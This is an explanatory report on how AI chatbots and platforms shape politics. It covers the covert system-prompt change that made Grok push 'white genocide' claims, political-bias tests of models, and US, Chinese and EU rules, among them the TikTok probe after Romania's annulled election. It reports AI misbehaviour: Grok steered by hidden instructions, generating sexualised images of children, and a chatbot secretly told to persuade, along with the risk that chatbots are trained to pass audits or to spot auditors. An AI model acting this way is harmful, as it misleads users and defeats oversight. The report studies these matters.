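When a user asked why Grok kept returning to the subject, it replied that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI", as AFP reported on SpaceDaily. Chatbots often give wrong accounts of their instructions, but this account was partly right. Grok's maker, xAI, said an "unauthorised modification" had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, according to IT-Online. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025) reported that xAI blamed an employee. Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier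 accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", so the inserted claims matched his views.

The person who made the change had got around xAI's review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident that February. Soon after the May incident, Grok questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether the same change was responsible.

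### Grok as a referee on X

Users can call Grok into any public conversation on X by tagging its account, and many do so to settle arguments. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 requests from March to May 2025. About 38% concerned politics. In 17.8% of requests, users wanted to know whether something was true, and in 12.5% they wanted Grok to join a debate, for example by saying who was right.

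For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok and found that elections, wars and social controversies were the dominant topics. When one user asked Grok which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose for competence and credibility, it gave Peter Obi "a narrow edge". ChatGPT, by contrast, told a West Virginia voter in 2026 that it should not say how to vote.

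Grok's verdicts often differ from those of professional fact-checkers, but fact-checkers also often differ from one another. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied more than 1.5 million requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, for fact-checks. In one version of the study, Grok's account on X agreed with fact-checkers on 54.5% of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 64.0%. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that in a newer version with 188 posts, the figures were 57.9% for the model Grok-3 and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. Grok has more trouble with breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes its difficulties in June 2025, when fake footage of air strikes was spreading on X.

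Wack and Warren examined 47,899 requests for Grok to check posts, made in early 2026. Among posts that Grok called either true or false, it called 51.4% true, so it did not simply confirm users' doubts. Community Notes, X's system for corrections written by volunteers, displayed a note on only 3.3% of the posts users had asked about, so Grok was often the only one of the two to give a verdict. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so the rest are hard to check.

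These verdicts can change beliefs. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions divided along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

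Bobek and colleagues found that most of Grok's replies reached few people and that 76.8% of users had called on it only once. In the conversations that Migliarini and colleagues collected, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than comparable posts by people. A slanted system prompt could therefore affect Grok's answers in many conversations on X, but few people would usually see each answer.

### Models from different countries and companies

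A company also shapes a model's politics through its choice of training text and post-training. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, looked for the effects in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They tested the models indirectly, by asking each one to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model read each description and rated the writer's attitude to the person from very negative to very positive. The researchers then averaged the ratings for figures who shared a political label, such as support for the European Union.

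American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

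Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, reports that the study has since appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*. The study's title goes further than its evidence, because Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences. A government, for example, can influence a model through its training text without the model's maker intending it. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how models judge text rather than how they write it. The models date from 2024, so the company comparisons may not hold for newer models.

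Newer research suggests that the language of a question can matter more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write favourable, critical and neutral passages about 14 topics in 16 languages. They used software to calculate where the neutral passages fell between the favourable and critical ones. Of the systematic variation in this position, 62% was related to language and 12% to the model. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between different prompts to the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, so a single answer is a poor guide to a model's politics. Because the method compares each model only with itself, it also would not detect a shift if a company's choices moved all three kinds of passage in the same direction.

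Buyl and colleagues avoid calling any model biased, because that would require a neutral position to measure from. One description of Snowden might stress that the leaks were illegal, and another the surveillance they exposed. Both could be accurate, and choosing between them involves a political judgement. They cite the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracy needs open competition between viewpoints. On that view, several models with different, known leanings are better for democracy than one model at an officially defined political centre.

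This argument is strong for questions of value but weaker for questions of fact, such as whether Grok's claims about South Africa were true. Researchers can also test whether a model treats opposing sides alike, even without a neutral position.

### Testing for political slant

Many tests use paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political sides. Suppose a tester asks a model for two persuasive essays, one arguing for more government spending on border enforcement and one arguing for less. The answers in this table are invented.

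| | Essay for more spending | Essay for less spending |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Three paragraphs with figures | Five bullet points without figures |
| Acknowledges the other side | No | Yes |
| Refusal | No | No |

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) judges such answers on even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. This pair would score badly on even-handedness, because one side received a much fuller case. One of the two answers acknowledges an opposing view. Neither is a refusal, so refusal rates alone would miss this slant. An overall rate can also hide unequal refusals. A model that refuses 6 of 100 left-wing requests and 2 of 100 right-wing ones has the same 4% refusal rate as a model that refuses 4 of each.

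Anthropic tested the models on 1,350 pairs of prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The choice of grader seems to matter fairly little, since GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. The test conditions were less equal, because Anthropic gave Claude its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

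*Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) tests how the slant and emotion of a question affect a model's answer. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, with five versions for each topic. On immigration, the versions ranged from a question about "racist border militarization" to one that began "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI's models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotional ones, and strongly worded liberal questions affected them most.

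OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Independent researchers have found clearer differences by asking models for the same thing about different subjects. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired subjects such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and Islam with Christianity. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique instead. On a scale where 100% means a judging model found no difference in tone or framing, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.5% and Grok 4.3 25.2%.

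The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to treat such pairs alike, which raised its score from 20.9% to 61.5%, so companies could reduce this kind of inconsistency. But Obama and Reagan had different records, so accurate answers about them should differ in some ways, and training a model to give matching answers could make it less accurate.

Refusals can also depend on which country a question is about. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two versions of Qwen3.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. No other model did so in more than 2.8%.

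All these tests use models as graders. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Stray, Yang and colleagues instead asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. Participants gave their own position on an issue and then said how much they approved of an answer, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers define the most neutral answer as the one whose approval from both sides is as high and as equal as possible. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

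| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give one paragraph to each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models pleased liberals more than conservatives. Both groups liked Grok's answers almost equally, but mainly because liberals liked them less than the other models' answers. Instructing GPT-5.4 to give each side a paragraph made its approval nearly even across the two groups and raised conservative approval by 0.08. People rated answers that argued only for their own side about 0.75, just slightly higher than balanced answers. But on abortion, conservatives liked the balanced answer much less than one that argued only for their side.

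Approval does not measure accuracy, and Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values rather than facts. The liberal lean fits other evidence. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models were told to answer a survey as American voters, they all came out on the Democratic side, and Grok was the most conservative on average. But the tests disagree about individual models. Gemini had the highest score in Anthropic's test, yet a later Gemini model pleased liberals more than conservatives. A company could therefore choose a test that made its model look neutral.

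### The US rules for federal purchases

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires factual answers to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

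The second principle is narrower than the order's title suggests because it covers only deliberate choices. An unintended lean that a model picked up from its training text may not violate it, and a political slant that the developer disclosed might also be allowed. A secret instruction like the one in Grok's prompt would clearly violate the principle, but the order applies only to models that agencies buy, so it would not have covered Grok's public replies on X. The European Union is investigating X under its own laws.

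The White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. They must put the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Sellers have to provide at least:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test results
- guides for users
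- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, including the system prompt, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and any changes the company made to comply with another country's regulations. The guidance does not specify a test or a required score. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where feasible.

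Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the guidance to its own contracts. The guidance expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### China's rules for public chatbots

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

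The Chinese rules specify the values that answers must support, while the American order calls for answers that favour no ideology. Under the American rules, companies can still offer the public any model they like. An American agency that is considering buying a Chinese model can ask whether the company altered the model to satisfy Chinese law.

It is hard to tell how much these rules affect the behaviour of Chinese models. Buyl and colleagues found that the models were especially critical of political figures opposed to the Chinese government. The rules would encourage such criticism, but state media in the training text could have the same effect. The models also differed by company, with Baidu's more favourable to China and Russia and Alibaba's more favourable to the United States and Europe, perhaps because Alibaba wanted to compete internationally.

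### Neutrality rules or disclosure

The main argument for rules on political content is that users cannot see who is influencing a chatbot's answers. People noticed the change to Grok's prompt because its replies were so strange, and a subtler instruction might have gone unnoticed for months. Government employees may use models to summarise research or draft letters to the public, so an agency has good reason to ask sellers about hidden political instructions. Sellers have an incentive to answer honestly if they could lose the contract for lying.

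Freedom of speech limits the American government's power to regulate the political content of models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled how far this protection covers a chatbot's answers, but a law that required all chatbots to be neutral would face a serious challenge. The government has more freedom when it chooses products for its own use.

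Purchasing rules can still affect the public if companies adjust the models they sell to everyone. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies reacted to the order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its test results as the administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI", but the company had been assessing its models for political bias since that February. A company could avoid changing its public models by giving agencies a separate system prompt, which the guidance allows.

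A more serious danger is that officials will treat agreement with the government as neutrality. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideology to keep out of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Because the guidance sets no test, an official could report an accurate but unwelcome answer about racial discrimination as a violation, and a company afraid of losing the contract might change the model's answer. A later administration could use the same wording against conservative answers. Buyl and colleagues warn that vague demands for neutrality invite this kind of abuse. In its favour, the guidance mostly requires documents and does not list approved opinions.

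Buyl and colleagues would rather regulators required companies to disclose the choices that shape a model's politics, and prevented a few models from dominating the market. The simplest form of disclosure is publishing system prompts, because journalists or rival companies can then spot a political instruction without anyone having to agree on what neutral means. xAI and Anthropic already publish theirs.

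However, outsiders cannot learn about a model's training text or post-training from a published system prompt, and they cannot easily confirm that the company is using it. Regular audits with paired prompts would help with both problems. If the model's answers shifted while the published prompt stayed the same, auditors would have grounds to ask the company what it had changed.

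## European Union rules on feeds, political advertising and AI

European Union law requires the largest companies to assess the risks their services pose to elections, label political advertisements and some AI-generated content, and give researchers access to data. It does not require feeds or chatbots to be politically neutral. The hardest test of these rules so far came in Romania, where a court annulled a presidential election in 2024 after a little-known candidate who had campaigned largely on TikTok won the first round. Nearly two years later, the EU was still investigating TikTok.

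### The annulled election in Romania

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, came first with 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Romanian authorities sent the European Commission, the EU's executive, classified documents alleging that networks of automated accounts had helped amplify massive disinformation campaigns on TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

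On 4 December, Romania's president published summaries of the intelligence. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and a user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. Two days later the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round, partly on the basis of these findings (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

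The published evidence that the campaign was coordinated was stronger than the evidence of who was behind it. The summaries likened the campaign to Russian operations in other countries but did not trace the accounts or the money to the Russian state. Later that month Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

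Nobody has measured how many votes the TikTok campaign won. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes, and the next two candidates about 1.77 million each. To put Georgescu in the runoff, the campaign would have needed to win about 350,000 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home, or about 230,000 from people who would otherwise have split evenly between the next two candidates. Those figures are 3.8% and 2.5% of everyone who voted, several times the 0.7-point effect of an average American campaign advertisement. But Georgescu was far less well known than the American nominees.

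On 17 December 2024 the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It is examining whether the company did enough to stop people from manipulating its feed algorithm with coordinated or automated accounts, and how it handled political advertisements and paid political content. The decision drew on the Romanian intelligence reports, TikTok's own risk assessments for 2023 and 2024 and internal company documents, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). To find a breach, the Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess or reduce the risk, but it does not have to prove that TikTok changed the election result or that Russia was responsible.

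Even so, the case has moved slowly. In January 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, confirmed to two Romanian members of the European Parliament that it was still open. The two members complained that European procedures establish the facts long after an election is over (Lupășteanu, 2026, *European Commission confirms investigation into Romania's elections and TikTok's interference*). In October 2026 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was still seeking a large amount of evidence from TikTok and that other European elections might provide more. TikTok has reported removing six covert networks aimed at Romanians in 2024.

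Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won Romania's new election in May 2025. The European Commission's investigation of TikTok had produced no findings by then, but the Romanian regulator had brought platforms and authorities together in March to stress-test their preparations, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*.

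### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Commission is investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to the largest online services since 2023. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that runs one has to:

1. assess, every year and before launching important new features, the risks its service creates, including risks to civic discourse and elections
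2. take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, for example by changing how its algorithm ranks posts
3. pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and publish reports on the risks and the audit
4. state in its terms which criteria matter most in ranking posts, and why
5. offer at least one version of each feed without profiling, which means without using personal data to predict what a user will like
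6. give approved researchers the data they need to study the risks.

Before an election like Romania's, TikTok would have to assess how easily someone could use fake accounts to push a candidate's videos into other people's feeds. If the risk was serious, the company could give less weight to likes from new accounts or look for undisclosed payments to influencers. The law leaves the choice of remedy largely to the company.

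When the European Commission thinks a company has broken the rules, it first issues preliminary findings. The company can then examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), which concerns scam advertisements, describes these steps. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

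### Testing the rules on feeds

Switching to a feed without profiling may have little effect on users' political views, because the experiment on X suggests that people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Many people will also never find or use the option. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen the one without profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, had brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

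The law also does not require the alternative feed to be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos popular in the user's region and around the world. Fake accounts that inflate a video's popularity could therefore push it into this feed too, so choosing it would not necessarily have protected Romanians.

The duty to explain ranking requires companies to name their main criteria but not to publish the numerical weights, so a user can learn that replies affect ranking without learning how much.

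The DSA's rules on access to data are more promising. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data that companies do not publish. With TikTok's records, they could estimate how many Romanians saw videos because of fake accounts, but not how many of those people changed their minds. Measuring that usually takes an experiment, and the DSA gives researchers no right to assign users to different feeds. Even the existing right to data has been hard to enforce. IT-Online reported that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data.

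### Enforcement against X and TikTok

The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches of the DSA, the first fine under that law. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users and that its archive of advertisements was unreliable (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The third breach concerned researchers' access to data (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*). None of the breaches concerned the political effects of X's feed algorithm, although the proceedings had begun two years earlier.

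On 26 January 2026 the Commission's press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building the chatbot Grok into its platform. The immediate cause was that users had asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and the chatbot had produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission also extended its older investigation of X's feed algorithm to cover the switch to ranking based on Grok. It ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

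Both investigations were pending in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included the chatbot because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission agrees, X will also have to consider political risks such as the unauthorised change to Grok's instructions in May 2025. If it does not, a company could leave a feature out of its risk assessment by treating it as a separate product.

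Enforcement against TikTok has gone further on children and compulsive use than on elections. In February 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok should gradually turn off features such as infinite scrolling and adapt its algorithm (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In November it issued another preliminary finding, about the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)). Changes to the algorithm could alter which political videos people see, but that is not the Commission's aim, and nobody has tested whether they would make an election harder to manipulate.

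The DSA's critics see it as a threat to free speech. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee argued in a 2025 report that the law pushes platforms into censoring lawful opinions worldwide, since a company may find it easier to apply one set of rules everywhere. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the American administration to scale back enforcement. The free-speech objection is strongest where the law is vague. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could describe a network of fake accounts, but also an unpopular opinion that spreads quickly, and a company that fears a fine may remove both. Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, has argued that the Commission isn't allowed to use the DSA to ban lawful speech and should stick to measures that don't depend on a post's viewpoint. His approach would still allow limits on fake accounts.

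### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot to fall under the DSA's strictest rules. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including those on electoral risks (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

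The designation clearly covers only the part of ChatGPT that searches the web, but many of the answers that could influence political opinion involve no search. The persuasive chatbots in the British experiments, for example, relied mostly on what they had learned in training. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that classing ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI some protection from liability for content.

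Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the rules could cover those conversations. A company has to assess systems related to its service as well as the service itself, and the chat function could count as a related system. The Commission has not decided whether it does. The dispute over Grok is similar, so a decision against X could also determine how much of ChatGPT the rules cover.

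The designation gives researchers a right to request data from OpenAI. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, is already using the same right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect similar research on which sources ChatGPT selects and cites. Such data could help determine how often ordinary users receive answers based on Russian propaganda, since earlier tests mostly used questions that the researchers wrote themselves.

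### Political advertising after Google and Meta withdrew

A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political, with the name of whoever paid for it and the election it concerns. A notice gives further details, such as the amount spent. Advertisers may target people online only with data those people provided and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. They may not profile people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or political opinion. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertisements about a vote in the three months before it.

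The regulation covers paid influencers as well as conventional advertisements. If someone pays a TikTok user to praise a candidate, the user has to disclose it. If the rule had been in force in 2024, it would have applied to the payments that Romanian intelligence described, but not to unpaid supporters or to the algorithm that recommended their videos to new viewers.

In response, Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would stop carrying political, electoral and social-issue advertising there. Both blamed legal uncertainty and requirements they considered unworkable. TikTok had already banned political advertisements in 2019. Campaigns in the EU therefore cannot openly buy advertising on some of the largest platforms, and the public archives of such advertisements have become less useful to researchers.

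The withdrawal probably changed few votes. Before the 2020 American election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed political advertisements from the feeds of about 37,000 Facebook users and 26,000 Instagram users for six weeks. They detected no effect on polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. But that experiment removed advertisements for famous candidates from both parties. A new party without a large following may lose more from the withdrawal, because advertising is one of the few ways it can reach people who don't already know it.

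The withdrawal also makes unpaid posts more important, and an algorithm determines who sees them. A campaign that cannot buy advertisements has more reason to write posts that provoke reactions, or to pay influencers secretly. No one has yet measured whether European campaigns have changed in this way.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how risky their use is. The EU amended it in July 2026, and the rules that bear on political persuasion now take effect on these dates:

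| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Visible labels on deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Rules for systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The Act prohibits nine practices, including harmful manipulation. DLA Piper (2025) lists the conditions for this ban. The system must use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company need not have intended to deceive anyone. The Commission's guidelines also call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm (FPF's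 *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

The chatbot that secretly argued about basic income for eight weeks would probably fall outside this ban. A hidden instruction to persuade could count as deceptive, but the average shift in opinion was so small that it might have been zero, and it would be difficult to show that any one user had made a different decision because of it. A much more persuasive system might meet that condition but not the one on harm. According to Freshfields, the guidelines define harm broadly, as physical, psychological, financial or economic. A vote cast for a different candidate does not clearly fit any of these categories.

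Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous when applied to disinformation. The European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that promote democracy, wants the guidelines to include concrete election examples (*Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act*). But a broader ban could make ordinary campaigning illegal whenever someone used AI for it, because political campaigns routinely try to change decisions with one-sided and emotional arguments.

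### Systems meant to influence votes

The Act's high-risk category includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Their makers must assess and manage risks, keep technical documentation and allow for human oversight before selling the systems in the EU. Tools that voters never encounter directly, such as software for scheduling rallies, are exempt.

The AI Act Service Desk, an information site run by the Commission, gives draft examples in *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. A chatbot that a party uses to win over voters is high-risk, and so is an application that recommends a party based on someone's answers. The chatbots that argued for candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments would therefore be high-risk if a campaign used them in the EU. A program that only drafts slogans for party staff to review would not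 be high-risk.

General feeds fall outside this category because it depends on intention, even though the Commission's draft guidelines acknowledge that feeds can influence political opinions. X's algorithm moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction in 2023, but it could have done so merely by promoting posts that drew reactions. The category does not cover unintended effects like that, which leaves them to the DSA.

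General chatbots are not covered if they have sufficient safeguards, such as declining to give voting advice or offering only neutral information about elections. Without them, a chatbot may count as a voting-advice tool, according to EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026). EPD wants the Commission to say this more clearly and to specify which safeguards are enough. This reading would give companies a strong incentive to make their chatbots refuse to recommend candidates. Such refusals might have prevented the bad voting advice that the Dutch data protection authority found in 2025, but they would also deny help to people who want to compare candidates on a long ballot.

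The rules are also weak against covert persuasion, because a system's intended purpose depends mainly on what its maker writes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that secretly set its chatbot to favour a political party would leave that purpose out of those documents. This would be illegal, but the authorities would need leaked documents or tests of the chatbot's answers to find out.

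The category was originally due to take effect in August 2026. The EU postponed it partly because the technical standards companies need to follow were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mostly extended deadlines and left the law's excessive demands in place. Because of the delay, the rules will not yet apply when France elects a president in April 2027.

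### Labels on AI-generated content

Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Generated text, images, audio and video have to contain marks that software can detect. Visible labels are mandatory only for deepfakes and for generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including politics, and has not had human review or editorial control (PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*).

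According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, human review has to be substantive, and a text loses its exemption from labelling if AI significantly changes it after a person has approved it. A party that publishes a thousand AI-generated articles therefore has to label them unless an editor checks each one properly and takes responsibility for it.

These rules better inform people about where a text comes from, but the evidence suggests they will do little to reduce persuasion. In an experiment, labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive, although warnings that someone may have prompted a chatbot to persuade people have worked better. The EU's labels do not include a chatbot's instructions, so users cannot tell from the label whether a chatbot is neutral or has been told to argue a position.

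### The European Democracy Shield

The Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025 as a plan to protect elections and public debate from manipulation. It is a set of measures rather than a new law for platforms. It includes a network of fact-checkers, a protocol under the DSA for responding to serious incidents, and a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU countries can share information about foreign interference.

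On 15 September 2026 the European Parliament approved its own recommendations for the Shield by 420 votes to 220, with 26 abstentions. The recommendations do not bind the Commission. Supporters cited Romania's annulled election as a reason for stronger European defences, according to Mediafax's *Cum vrea UE să oprească un nou „caz Romania* (2026).

Sharing information faster would address a weakness in the Romanian case, where the Commission received the intelligence only after the first round, but it would not make the evidence more conclusive. If authorities act on early warnings, they will sometimes restrict accounts that turn out to belong to genuine supporters. Critics fear that governments will treat opposition to their policies as foreign interference, which is easier when the evidence is secret. If authorities published the evidence once an investigation allowed it, courts and journalists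 could check whether this had happened.

### Proposals for auditing chatbots

One proposal that goes beyond current law is for regular independent audits. Auditors could use a system like Greene and Shapiro's to ask popular chatbots the same political questions every week, in several languages and from accounts with different histories.

Even infrequent steering would be visible in a large enough sample. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot with hidden instructions raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If auditors held 100 comparable conversations, the chance of seeing at least one such remark would be

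1 − (1 − 0.034)^100 ≈ 97%

With 20 conversations, the chance would be only about 50%. One remark would not prove anything, since an ordinary chatbot may occasionally mention the subject. Auditors would also need a record of how often the subject came up before.

The DSA's annual audits are not a substitute, because the company chooses and pays the auditor, who checks whether it has met its legal duties, and current rules do not require a standard test of political answers. But if the tests were public and predictable, a company could train its chatbot to pass them or recognise the auditors' accounts. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some questions secret and using conversations that volunteers donate.

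An official score for political balance would have the same problem as the neutrality rules in the United States, because someone in government would have to decide what balance means. Audits that publish changes and differences between users, without a pass mark, would leave that judgement to the public. They would also be easier to defend on free-speech grounds, because no company would have to change a lawful answer.

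Stanford researchers who compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how much AI companies disclose, have long pressed for more information about training data. The AI Act already requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. For text collected from the web, the official template calls for large companies to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken from each.

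Such a list would reveal heavy use of a state news site but would miss much of the Chinese state wording that Waight and colleagues found, because most of it had spread to other sites. Researchers would need to search the text itself to find it. Companies object that full disclosure would expose trade secrets, and it could also expose personal information and invite copyright claims. Letting approved researchers search the data on the company's computers, without copying it, would meet some of these objections.

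### Letting users or cross-party approval rank posts

Another proposal would let users choose who ranks their feed. In 2020, Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford suggested that platforms open their feeds to outside companies' ranking software, which the group called middleware. A user might choose a newspaper's ranking or one that hides insults. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have built.

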